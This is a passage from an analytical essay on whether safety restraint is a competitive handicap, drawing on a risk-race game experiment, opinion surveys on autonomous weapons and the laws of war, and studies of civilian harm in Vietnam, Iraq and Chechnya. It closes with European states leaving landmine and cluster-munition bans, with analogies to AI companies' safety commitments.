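Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Exploratory results are weaker evidence than preregistered ones, because researchers who look for enough patterns will find some by chance.

Players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, which was the clearest pattern in the results. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.84. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. These figures apply to players who had just played Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race.

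The type of regression they had planned in advance gives a weaker result. It accounts for each pair's general level of recklessness and tests whether a player reacts to the rival's last move beyond that level. The coefficient falls to 0.282, which multiplies the odds by 1.33 and would turn an even chance into 57%. The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Players probably did respond to reckless rivals, but the estimated size of the response depends a lot on the method.

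The evidence is weaker for the paper's title claim, that falling behind makes players reckless. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about 34%, and each step ahead lowered them by about 26%. This estimate is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the regression leaves out the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is reversed, and being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler regression that averages over all these situations also finds, if anything, slightly more Unsafe play among players who were ahead.

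Even a solid pattern in this game would be weak evidence about AI laboratories. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an accident at a laboratory could hurt its rivals and the public. The volunteers, 44% of whom were from South Africa, played a few rounds and had no boards, regulators or reputations to consider. They all had a rival, so without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show that competition made anybody less careful. And because each move depended on everything before it, Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the association with a rival's last move as cause and effect.

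They then built a model that adds a new kind of player to Han and colleagues' race, a reciprocator that opens with Unsafe and then copies its rival. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only strategy stable against the others is to open with Safe and then copy the rival. At 10% and 60%, the stable strategies open with Unsafe. This suggests that conditional restraint takes hold only when the danger to the cheater is large enough, although the model matched the volunteers' behaviour best when it included a lot of random noise.

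### When the enemy breaks the rules

The law of war forbids various acts even when the enemy has committed them. On paper, these are unilateral commitments. If voters treat them as conditional, a democratic government may find it easier to abandon them once the enemy does.

It is an open question whether international law influences voters. Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, notes that theories of how domestic politics makes states comply often assume it does, and he designed an experiment to test this assumption. Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to obey the laws of war. He describes his results as "qualified support" for research suggesting that democracies may comply when they expect the other side to comply too.

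Chu (2019), in *A Clash of Norms*, compared two ways citizens might respond to learning that international law protects prisoners of war. They might come to oppose abuse whatever the enemy does, or they might see the law as a bargain and feel free to break it when the enemy has. In Chu's survey experiments in the United States, people's preferences depended on the enemy's behaviour, as the second account predicts. The effect was largest among people who believed their country had a legal commitment to treat prisoners humanely.

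Believing in the commitment did not make people less interested in what the enemy was doing, apparently because many Americans hear "we have promised" as "both sides have promised". Chu's subjects were thinking about prisoners rather than AI, but a company's staff and investors could similarly assume that its unilateral commitment lapses when a rival ignores it, even if the text says otherwise.

Earlier studies had found no such effect, and Chu traces this to their control groups. Suppose a researcher tells one group that the enemy tortures prisoners and tells the other group nothing. If people in the second group already assume it does, the two groups will give similar answers, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the enemy's conduct doesn't matter. For a fair test, the researcher has to tell the second group that the enemy treats its prisoners well. The same problem could affect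 a poll on whether a country should slow down its AI companies if the question doesn't mention other countries, because respondents will make their own assumptions about them.

### When others are building the weapon

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans how they felt about fully autonomous weapons, which find and kill people without human control, and had them explain their answers in their own words. Most respondents opposed the weapons, as did most of the military personnel in her survey, she recalls in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). Opponents tended to cite moral principles. The vast majority of supporters gave no humanitarian reason and wanted the weapons to protect their own side's forces.

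In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Horowitz (2016) defends his experiment on how firmly Americans oppose autonomous weapons. Among respondents given no further information, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Others first read about situations in which, for example, the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say that such weapons offend the public conscience, a standard with some weight in the law of war.

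Carpenter objects that Horowitz told people about the weapons' advantages but never about robots that malfunction or kill civilians. In her view, he measured how far people will depart from their moral beliefs when an expert invites them to. Horowitz replies that most people know little about the subject and form opinions from the arguments of politicians and campaigners, so an experiment should imitate those arguments. He already expected that a condition in which the weapons performed worse would increase opposition, so he left it out.

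Both have a point, but the objection matters less when the question is what changes people's beliefs about restraint. Horowitz's method is a reasonable way to test how people respond when they accept that restraint is a disadvantage. It can't show that the disadvantage is real, because the experimenter asserts it. Framing can also favour restraint. Carpenter cites research by Sarah Kreps, who found that support for drone strikes falls when pollsters stop assuming that the strikes are legal and effective, and falls further when they let respondents consider civilian casualties.

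The most direct evidence about rivals comes from survey questions that mention them. In a survey of adult internet users by Brookings, an American research institute, 30% thought AI should be developed for warfare, 39% thought it should not, and 32% were unsure. When asked what the United States should do if adversaries were already developing such weapons, 45% thought it should develop them too, 25% thought it should not, and 30% didn't know. Support was 15 points higher and opposition 14 points lower under that assumption, while the share who were unsure barely changed.

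Horowitz made a stronger claim in a lecture, saying that moral qualms go away once people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*). But most of the qualms remained in the Brookings survey, where 55% of respondents still either opposed developing the weapons or couldn't decide.

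*AI on the Battlefield* reports a more recent experiment, part of a survey of 2,500 Americans. Telling respondents that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for the weapons but did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This fits the view that restraint is a handicap only when a country accepts it alone. It also means that a poll about unilateral restraint can't show how the public would receive an agreement.

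The effect of news about allies is harder to explain. *AI on the Battlefield* attributes support for the weapons to concern for security, but an ally's weapons are not much of a threat. Respondents may not want their country to fall behind anybody, or they may take an ally's programme as a sign that such weapons are acceptable. If the second explanation is right, rivals' conduct could weaken support for a commitment even among people who see no competitive danger in keeping it.

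*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* describes a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the type of adversary had no significant effect on support for using autonomous weapons. Most earlier experiments had studied only Americans, and many had used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval. The four-country experiment varied the adversary's identity rather than its behaviour, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people react to what other countries build.

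Support for autonomous weapons was also higher when the stakes were higher. In surveys from 2018 and 2020, *Adopting AI* (2023) found average support of 2.31 for autonomous weapons in a situation of high importance to American national security, compared with 2.03 for such weapons in general. Respondents may have been reacting to the emergency rather than to any particular rival.

### Opinion across nine countries

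*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. It asked about six military uses of AI, from advice on non-lethal decisions to fully autonomous killing. Support fell as uses became more lethal and as machines took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

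Respondents who thought that AI benefits society were much more likely to support its military uses, and this belief was the strongest predictor of support. Greater readiness to use military force was the second strongest. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for support of fully autonomous killing. A limit on that use alone would therefore have far more public support than a general refusal to supply armies with AI.

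Jungherr and colleagues expected people who see greater risks in AI to support military AI less, but those people supported it more. The researchers suggest that some of them see the weapons as a strategic necessity. If so, warnings about AI's dangers may persuade part of the public that its own side must have it first. The survey can't confirm this explanation because it only found correlations between attitudes. People who think AI is powerful might expect both more harm and more military value from it.

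In Europe, distrust of Russia was associated with greater support for military AI, although differences between the nine countries surveyed were only moderate. Europeans who distrust Russia may support military AI because they doubt Russia would observe a shared limit or because they feel more threatened, and the survey doesn't separate the two.

Surveys may change the opinions they measure. According to UMass Amherst, political scientists from Dartmouth and Stanford had reported that Americans would support attacks on an Iranian city even if two million civilians died. Carpenter and her colleague Alex Montgomery found this misleading, because Americans are more willing to accept war crimes when nobody has mentioned the Geneva Conventions. *Breaking Bad* adds that merely asking people for their preference about war crimes worsens their understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations.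 Telling them about earlier findings can also increase their support for the crimes. Repeating that everybody expects a rule to fail may therefore make failure more likely.

### What training changes

Unlike most members of the public, officers may have to face the consequences of restraint in battle. In *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, Bell (2022) asked whether training can lead soldiers to adopt the norms of the law of war. In a later summary for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Bell describes surveys of 1,126 US Army officer trainees, who had to weigh gaining military advantage, protecting their own unit and protecting civilians against one another, a choice he calls the "combatant's trilemma".

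Bell compared three routes to becoming an officer. The US Military Academy at West Point trains cadets for four years and spends the most time on the law of war and military ethics. The Reserve Officer Training Corps (ROTC) teaches students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School takes three months. All three teach the same norms, but ROTC and Officer Candidate School teach them less intensively.

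One question was whether trainees would risk the safety of their own unit to limit civilian deaths. At the start of training, trainees in all three programmes were ambivalent or put their unit first. By the end, those in the two less intensive programmes had changed little or not at all, while West Point cadets had shifted significantly and put civilians first. Less intensive training did have an effect when the choice was between civilians and a military objective. It seems to take more training to persuade officers to accept danger to their own soldiers than to accept a harder mission.

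Bell surveyed trainees at either the beginning or the end of their programmes and did not assign them to programmes at random. West Point may attract people who are readier to adopt its values, and four years of military life teach more than the law of war. Civilian students in a comparison group showed no change between the beginning and end of university, so age and a degree probably don't explain the shift. Views also differed by political leaning. In *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed cadets in 12 ROTC battalions who were about to become officers, and found that those who leaned Democratic generally gave civilian protection more priority than those who leaned Republican.

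To see whether attitudes persist in combat, Bell also surveyed veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their unit leaders. They reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more often than other officers but general rules about as often, so the graduates don't appear to have been simply stricter. Veterans also said that units protected civilians much more when leaders presented doing so as right or as part of being an American soldier. This held after Bell took account of the threat from the enemy, time under fire and morale. But the same veterans described both the leader and the unit, and a soldier who is proud of a unit may remember both favourably.

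The trilemma doesn't specify whether the enemy obeys the law, so Bell's surveys can't show whether training would reduce the reciprocity that Chu found. The trainees also didn't have to change their minds about the disadvantages of restraint. The question about risking the unit's safety assumes the danger, so a cadet who agrees with it accepts that danger without denying it. Training may therefore sustain a commitment among people who still regard it as a handicap.

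## The record of war: whether forces that spared civilians and prisoners fought worse

Armies have spared civilians in some places and harmed them in others, often within the same war, so their records can be compared to check whether restraint weakens an army. The most detailed comparisons come from insurgencies, in which a government and its allies fight irregular forces who live among the population.

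### Whether treaties restrain armies

A treaty can handicap an army only if the army complies with it. In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Valentino, Huth and Croco examined every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, intentionally killed fewer civilians than non-members did. This was true even of democracies, and of wars in which both sides had joined. States did kill significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, long wars, campaigns against insurgents and wars with expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues argue that combatants kill civilians when they expect the killing to force an early surrender or cripple the enemy's war production.

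*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) finds a larger role for treaties. Morrow argues that states keep the rules because each side can answer a violation in kind, and that reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the treaty. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply, while ratification made no difference to the conduct of other states. A government can withhold a weapon from its army more easily than it can supervise every soldier who takes a prisoner, and compliance was lowest on the issues where individual soldiers had the most scope to break the rules.

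The disagreement about democracies may come from what each study measured. Valentino and colleagues looked only at the killing of civilians, whereas Morrow compared several issues. According to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, his book rates each country in each pair of enemies on nine issues, including the treatment of prisoners. *International humanitarian law's old questions and new perspectives* (2017) criticizes Valentino and colleagues for treating the rules on civilians as clear since 1907, and argues that it is very hard to establish how many civilians an army killed on purpose.

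Neither study shows whether restraint makes a state less likely to win, because both treat restraint as the outcome to explain. A state could sign every convention, bomb cities anyway and win, and its victory would not be evidence of how sparing cities affects the result. To measure that effect, researchers have to compare forces by how they treated civilians and prisoners, whatever treaties their states had signed.

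### Desperate armies and strong ones

Simply checking whether brutal armies lose more often would be misleading, because an army may turn on civilians because it is already losing. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) make this point in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, citing research by the political scientist Alexander Downes, who found that such pressure drives states to harm civilians in wars between states. Restraint would then be associated with victory even if it did nothing to cause it. Restraint is also easier for strong armies, since an army with precise weapons and plenty of reserves can let a doubtful target go.

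The bias can also make brutality look more effective than it is. Downes lists several wars in which the side that harmed civilians won, but a government can strengthen its enemies by killing civilians and still win because it has more soldiers and money. Lists of brutal winners and brutal losers are therefore both weak evidence of whether harming civilians helps win wars.

Of the South Vietnamese hamlets that insurgents fully controlled in July 1969, 41% had American bombs fall nearby in September, compared with less than 1% of hamlets that the government fully controlled. Bombing and insurgent control would therefore have been correlated even if the bombs had no effect. The better studies address this by comparing places that were alike before the violence, or by looking at violence whose location was partly due to chance.

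### Bombing and the control of villages

American officers regularly rated how far the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, controlled South Vietnam's hamlets. Kocher and colleagues combined these ratings for more than 10,000 hamlets with pilots' reports of where they dropped bombs. Among hamlets with the same rating in July 1969, they compared those that had a bombing mission within two kilometres in September with those that did not. The table, calculated from their results, shows the hamlets' ratings in December.

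| Control in July | Change by December | Not bombed | Bombed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurgent | Still under full insurgent control | 51% | 74% |
| Moderate insurgent | Contested or under the government | 50% | 39% |
| Contested | Under the government | 29% | 23% |
| Moderate government | Contested or under insurgents | 25% | 36% |

The bombed hamlets did worse for the government in every row, although in the contested hamlets the difference could easily be chance.

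A hamlet might still have been bombed because insurgents were gaining strength nearby. Kocher and colleagues therefore adjusted for insurgent control in the surrounding district and for the hamlet's terrain, wealth and population. After these adjustments, each additional mission multiplied the odds of a higher level of insurgent control by about 1.06, so ten missions would multiply them by about 1.8. The officers' ratings had a reputation for overstating American success, but a general bias of that kind would not make bombed hamlets look worse than similar unbombed ones.

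Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found a better source of near-random variation in bombing. The US Air Force planned its weekly missions partly with a security score from 1 to 5, which a computer calculated from the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet and rounded to a whole number before printing. Planners would therefore have seen a 2 for a hamlet that scored 2.49 and a 3 for one that scored 2.51, though the two barely differed. Hamlets just below such a threshold were significantly more likely to be bombed, so those just above it make a good comparison group.

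An average amount of bombing, compared with none, made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad. On average, 38% of villages had one. Bombing also made the insurgents' political organisation 25 points more likely to be active, and an insurgent attack on local forces, officials or civilians 9 points more likely. The local government became 25 points less likely to collect taxes. The damage then lowered the hamlet's next security score, which made further bombing more likely.

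Two checks by Dell and Querubin make the result more convincing. In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to the planners, and hamlets on either side of the thresholds fared alike. Nearby villages showed little sign of becoming safer, so the insurgents had not simply moved.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. On one side, the US Marines placed soldiers in villages and paid for development projects, while on the other, the US Army relied on heavy firepower and on raids to find and destroy the enemy. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their residents thought better of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. But Dell and Querubin can't separate the effect of the Marines' lighter use of firepower from that of their living in the villages and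 paying for development.

On this evidence, a rule against bombing near hamlets would not have handicapped the American side and would probably have helped it. This conclusion applies to missions that planners chose in advance from security scores. Air strikes may help more when soldiers under fire call for them, and a rule that denied those requests could lead to deaths that neither study counts.

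### Civilians as informants

Armies that fight insurgents usually have more firepower than they can use, because they can't find the enemy. Civilians often know who planted a bomb or where fighters sleep, but they may stop telling soldiers if the soldiers kill their neighbours. The army then makes fewer arrests, and insurgents can attack more often. By the same reasoning, more people should inform on insurgents who kill bystanders.

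In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro tested this on the war in Iraq. They used weekly data on attacks against the American-led Coalition and Iraqi government forces in 104 districts between February 2004 and February 2009, and records of civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit group. Their method relies on the idea that, among districts with similar recent violence, the number of bystanders killed in a given week should be largely a matter of luck, because whether a stray bullet kills somebody depends on who happens to be in its path.

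When they matched districts in this way, each civilian killed by the Coalition led to about 0.16 more insurgent attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. The median incident killed two civilians, which corresponds to 0.9 extra attacks in a district of average size. The increase lasted between two and five weeks.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. Condra and Shapiro also ran a regression on week-to-week changes, which gives 0.0027 extra attacks per 100,000 residents for each civilian killed, about a sixtieth of the matched estimate. Both methods find an increase in attacks. For killings by insurgents, both find a drop in later attacks, but it is statistically significant only in the regression.

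The details fit the idea that informants matter. After Coalition killings, shootings and roadside bombings increased, which a timely tip can prevent, but attacks with rockets and similar weapons, which insurgents can fire from far away, did not. The effect also came from the more urban districts, and was absent or reversed in the others. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2016) later used declassified records of tips and found that Coalition forces received fewer after government forces accidentally killed civilians. According to the version published in 2021, they received more when insurgents had done the killing.

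The same researchers found a longer-lasting effect in Afghanistan. Shapiro told an audience in Washington that avoiding two incidents that harm civilians meant one fewer attack in an average district over the next six weeks, RFE/RL reported. Dell and Querubin note that this longer effect, over six weeks to six months, appeared in Afghanistan but not in Iraq.

Shapiro, a former naval special forces officer, argued that sparing civilians saves American lives, but his own figures for Helmand Province show that the saving can be small. Ten fewer incidents of civilian harm meant six fewer attacks on American personnel and one fewer American casualty. If two soldiers had become casualties because of extra risks they took to prevent those ten incidents, restraint would have caused more American casualties than it prevented over that period. Condra and Shapiro's data on Iraq don't include Coalition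 casualties, so they can't show whether restraint reduced those casualties overall. The two measured one benefit of restraint, which a commander would still have to weigh against the danger of holding fire.

American leaders nevertheless came to believe that sparing civilians had a large benefit. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, told Congress in January 2009 that civilian casualties were "doing us enormous harm in Afghanistan". He feared that Afghans would come to see the Americans as part of the problem. An official who believes this will see limits on force as a way to help win the war rather than as a concession. Advocates of a race to the top hope AI executives will come to see safety in roughly the same way.

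### When terror suppressed a revolt

Russian shelling in Chechnya had the opposite effect from American bombing in Vietnam, at least for a time. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) covers 159 artillery strikes on or near Chechen settlements between 2000 and 2005. One base fired 71% of the shelling, following a Russian doctrine of firing at random intervals to make movement dangerous for insurgents. Most strikes from the other base were accidents or the work of drunken soldiers. Whether a village was hit therefore had little to do with how rebellious it was.

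Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled. The pairs were matched on size, poverty, altitude and other traits, and on the number of insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps in the previous 90 days. Between the 90 days before a strike and the 90 days after it, the average number of insurgent attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The difference between the two changes is about half an attack per village, or 24%. Attacks did not increase in neighbouring villages.

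These strikes killed at least 265 people. Lyall estimates that they prevented about 81 attacks, which would have killed some 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen. Nearly four civilians therefore died for every soldier or militiaman saved. He calls this violence morally abhorrent and a war crime, but he also warns human rights campaigners that their best rhetorical argument, that such violence doesn't work, will sometimes be false.

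He suggests that shelling can turn villagers against the insurgents, who draw fire on the village and can't protect it. The villagers may then form their own militias, side with the government or ask the fighters to stop. Kocher and colleagues think this could explain why Chechnya differed from Vietnam. Chechen fighters belonged to small local groups that their neighbours could pressure, while the Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and powerful outside support.

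They also argue that a fall in attacks may mean the government has lost a village, because insurgents who fully control a village have no reason to attack anybody there. For this reason, their study measured control. Yet insurgents did not obviously gain ground in Chechnya as a whole, where Lyall puts their number at 10,000 to 12,000 at the start of the war and 500 to 750 by 2005.

A more damaging objection is that Lyall's 90-day comparison was too short to capture delayed revenge. Souleimanov and Siroky (2016), in *Random or Retributive?*, accept that violence reduced insurgent activity locally in the short run, but they found from ethnographic evidence in Chechen villages that revenge came later. After random violence, insurgents struck in the same area at least six months later. When Russian forces had deliberately punished a village, its avengers waited at least nine months and struck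 elsewhere, to avoid bringing further punishment on their families and neighbours. Lyall had looked for delayed revenge and found that a first attack was most likely within two weeks of a strike, which is evidence against a delay of some weeks but not against one of half a year.

Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. He argues that low and moderate levels of government violence provoke rebels, but that violence above a threshold suppresses them because they lose supporters faster than they can replace them. Civilians who mainly want to survive will then obey whichever side is more dangerous to defy, even if that side kills more innocent people.

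In his theory, violence is a substitute for information. Suppose rebels hit three government supporters with every four bullets, while the government, which doesn't know who the rebels are, hits only one rebel supporter with four. The government must fire three times as many bullets to hit as many opponents, and most of those bullets will hit other people. It would need far less force if it had better intelligence or could cut the rebels off from foreign help.

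Zhukov found the predicted rise and fall in monthly data from 14 Chechen districts between 2000 and 2012, and in datasets on conflicts in 71 countries. The threshold varied from place to place. His measure of government violence includes arrests and targeted killings as well as shelling, so it shows the effect of how much force was used, not strictly the effect of obeying or breaking the law of war.

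Older cases support the claim that extreme measures can work. Lyall cites the concentration camps of the Boer War and the suppression of the Sanusi uprising in Libya, where the authorities removed the population the fighters depended on. Other scholars argue that the Guatemalan army's brutal reprisals against whole communities were effective. Zhukov lists Downes and Cochran (2010) among the scholars who see repression as a deterrent. None of these cases includes a comparison as careful as Lyall's, and people who study famous victories tend to overlook places where the same methods failed.

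An episode from the Second World War shows how easily such cases mislead in either direction. After German troops destroyed the Russian village of Liakhovo, the existing partisan bands in its region split in half because gathering in large groups had become too dangerous, according to the historian Alexander Hill, whom Lyall cites. The number of bands rose from 39 to 74, which could be mistaken for a surge of recruits. German repression held the partisans down until the autumn of 1943, when it became clear that Germany was losing the war. By 1944 some 24,000 local people had joined the partisans.

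If Zhukov is right, whether restraint hurts a government depends on how much violence it would otherwise be willing to use. If it would never approach the threshold, its violence only provokes more resistance, so a stricter limit helps it. A government prepared to depopulate a province may give up a quick victory by holding back, but after such a victory it would have to keep its police state. Zhukov points out that two centuries of Russian and Soviet suppression, including mass deportation, did not prevent violence from returning to Chechnya in the 1990s.

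### Prisoners and surrender

Sparing prisoners could help an army by making its enemies more willing to surrender. Suppose surrounded soldiers think they have a 40% chance of dying if they fight on. If they expect their captors to kill half of all prisoners, they will fight. If they expect food, shelter and a return home after the war, many will surrender, and the other side takes the position without further losses. The army benefits only if enemy soldiers have heard that it treats prisoners well and believe it.

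Prisoners need guards, food and transport, which a hard-pressed army may not have. But killing them invites the enemy to do the same, so an army that spares prisoners protects its own captured soldiers as long as the enemy reciprocates. In *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, Morrow writes that the legal system built up in the twentieth century improved the treatment of prisoners in some cases, but in others failed to stop states from abusing and murdering soldiers who had surrendered.

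That variation makes a comparison possible, but the number of prisoners an army takes is a poor measure of its reputation. Soldiers also surrender because they are hungry, surrounded or out of ammunition, and a winning army will capture many of them however it treats prisoners. A fair test would compare soldiers in equally hopeless positions who expected different treatment.

A leaflet from Vietnam, which Kocher and colleagues quote, shows how hard it is to separate the two influences. It urged readers to follow 70,000 others who had used a pass to return to a comfortable life, or else "stay and die in suffering and horrible danger". Even if 70,000 people did use the pass, the number can't show whether the promise or the bombs persuaded them. The leaflet does suggest that decent treatment can be useful even to a force that terrorises civilians, because threatening those who keep fighting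 has little effect if those who give up die too.

### Discipline, allies and consent at home

Restraint may also go with military success because both depend on discipline. An army whose soldiers hold fire on command can probably get them to do other difficult things, such as keeping a position under attack. The drunken gunners in Chechnya belonged to an army that lacked this discipline. In Andrew Bell's surveys of American veterans, units protected civilians more when their leaders presented this as right, which suggests that leadership matters. If discipline is the common cause, an army that copies a strict rule it cannot enforce will gain nothing in battle.

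Foreign support could help or hurt a brutal force. In Zhukov's theory, rebels with outside help can withstand more repression, so if a government's brutality leads horrified foreigners to send the rebels money and weapons, it may need even more repression to put down the rebellion. It may also lose allies. These arguments are reasonable, but none of the studies of Iraq, Vietnam or Chechnya isolates the effect of foreign support.

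Public support for how a war is fought matters more in some countries than in others. Condra and Shapiro note that liberal democracies face substantial pressure to protect civilians. Lyall suggests that weak public opposition to Russian excesses in Chechnya may have left the Kremlin less constrained. A democracy could therefore lose support at home by using methods that would do an autocracy no political harm. However, Jonathan Chu's experiments on attitudes to the treatment of prisoners imply that voters become more tolerant of abuse when the enemy commits it too.

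### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

None of these studies examined a company, so any lesson for AI developers is an argument by analogy and not a finding.

Information from civilians, the mechanism with the best evidence, has only a weak counterpart among AI companies. These companies depend on users, security researchers and their own employees to report faults, and people probably report more to a company they trust to act. But a fault report improves one company's product without weakening its competitors, whereas a tip in Iraq could lead to an insurgent's arrest. A closer match would be a government sharing intelligence about hackers or spies with a developer it trusts.

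Surrender has no direct equivalent in a market, although researchers who leave one company for another resemble defectors. If they care about safety, a company with credible commitments could gain more from them than an army gains from prisoners, because they can start work at once. But researchers also choose employers for pay, computing power and the chance to work on the best models, so a company that falls behind because of its commitments could lose recruits as well as attract them.

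The point about discipline applies fairly well to AI companies. A company that can stop a profitable launch when a test fails has shown that its managers control what it releases, which should also help it avoid ordinary faults. As in an army, the benefit would come from that control rather than from publishing the rule.

Public consent also matters to AI companies. In Iraq, civilians seem to have punished whichever side did the killing, but the public may not distinguish between AI companies in this way. If one careless developer causes a disaster, legislators may restrict all of them, including careful ones that had not profited from rushing.

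Civilians in a war zone can also respond quickly. In Iraq, soldiers needed something from the people they endangered, and attacks increased within a week. Many of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no such leverage over the company that causes it. The evidence from war, like the commercial rewards for safety, is therefore more encouraging for commitments that prevent frequent, visible harm than for those meant to prevent rare disasters.

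The record of war applies more directly to armies that use AI. If a limit on autonomous weapons prevented accidental killings in a town whose people might inform on insurgents, it could help the army just as other efforts to spare civilians do. In a battle between two states' forces far from any town, the limit would not bring that benefit, and an army with slower or less capable weapons might lose.

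None of these studies includes a close parallel to a promise to delay or stop development. The Marines in Vietnam used their firepower more sparingly than the Army, but they did not agree to go without better weapons while the enemy acquired them. States have sometimes accepted limits of that kind, on particular weapons or on how their forces may use them, and have later had to decide whether to keep those limits.

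## Restraints that states adopted and later dropped or loosened

Five European countries gave up anti-personnel mines when they didn't expect to need them. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, their governments decided they might need them after all and reversed course. The United States has both tightened and loosened its limits on soldiers' use of force, and the European Union has postponed part of its AI law. But the United States never reversed its 1969 decision to give up biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union went on to build a huge secret arsenal of them.

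### Mines and cluster munitions

The Ottawa Convention, in force since 1999, prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The American Society of International Law counts 164 ratifications but notes that the United States, China, India and Israel are not parties. Russia has not joined either, according to Oleniak's *Baltic States and Poland announce withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*. Members that border Russia have therefore always accepted a limit that their most likely enemy rejects.

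Giving up anti-personnel mines seemed a small sacrifice partly because the ban is narrow. It covers mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or coming near, so armies could keep mines designed for vehicles and charges that a soldier detonates by hand. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a study of 26 conflicts, which found that anti-personnel mines had usually made little or no difference to the outcome. The Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered NATO, when few of their allies expected a Russian attack. Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, did not join until 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. Poland ratified the treaty the same year.

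Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led states to reconsider these restraints. Lithuania acted first, though its decision concerned a different weapon. On 18 July 2024, its parliament voted to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty that bans shells and bombs that scatter many smaller explosives. Officials argued that Russia was using such weapons and that Lithuania needed every available means of defence, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Withdraws from Cluster Munitions Ban, Citing Security Concerns*.

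Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect on 6 March 2025. In *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal*, the Philippine ambassador Carlos Sorreta, speaking for the treaty's presidency, called it the first withdrawal by any state from a multilateral treaty banning a whole class of weapons. He hoped there would be no others. Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines.

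In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence, the ministers wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased". Breaking Defense (2025) reported that they wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the alliance's eastern flank. According to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, the three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, with Finland's due to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

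Much of the official case for leaving the landmine treaty was about the message it would send. Bangkok Post's *Poland, Baltics signal plans to withdraw from landmines treaty* quotes Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, calling the move "a very strong political declaration" of his country's determination to defend itself. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence spoke of a "strategic message", a phrase its minister had already used about cluster munitions. A government can send such a message even if it lays no mines and mines are of little use.

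The ministers published no estimate of how long anti-personnel mines would delay an invader or how many of their own soldiers the mines would save, though such estimates may exist in secret plans. The best public evidence came from Ukraine, where Russian minefields slowed the counter-offensive of 2023. But those fields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which none of the five countries had given up. Anti-personnel mines make a mixed field harder to clear because they kill the engineers clearing it, but the fighting in Ukraine doesn't show how much weaker a field would be without them.

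Opponents argued mainly about the harm to civilians. The ICRC (2025) objected that many of the small explosives in cluster munitions fail to go off on impact and remain dangerous for years, which keeps families from returning home. Amnesty International called Lithuania's exit "disastrous", SpaceWar reported. Lithuania promised to collect unexploded munitions as soon as possible after any military operation, according to NV's *Vilnius exits cluster munitions treaty, citing Russian threat* (2025). MAG acknowledged that Russia's neighbours had "legitimate fears" and asked them to keep observing the mine ban's norms from outside. Neither side's arguments rebut the other's, since the ministers argued that the weapons would help stop an invasion and the opponents that they harm civilians.

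The rules for leaving also explain the timing. Under both treaties, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a country at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted the bans to hold in wartime, when governments would be most tempted to break them. A government that fears an attack therefore has to leave in peacetime, before it knows whether it will need the weapon. If the ban had lapsed when a non-member invaded, Finland might have felt safe staying in, but a country that had destroyed its mines would still have needed time to make more.

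### Rules of engagement in Afghanistan

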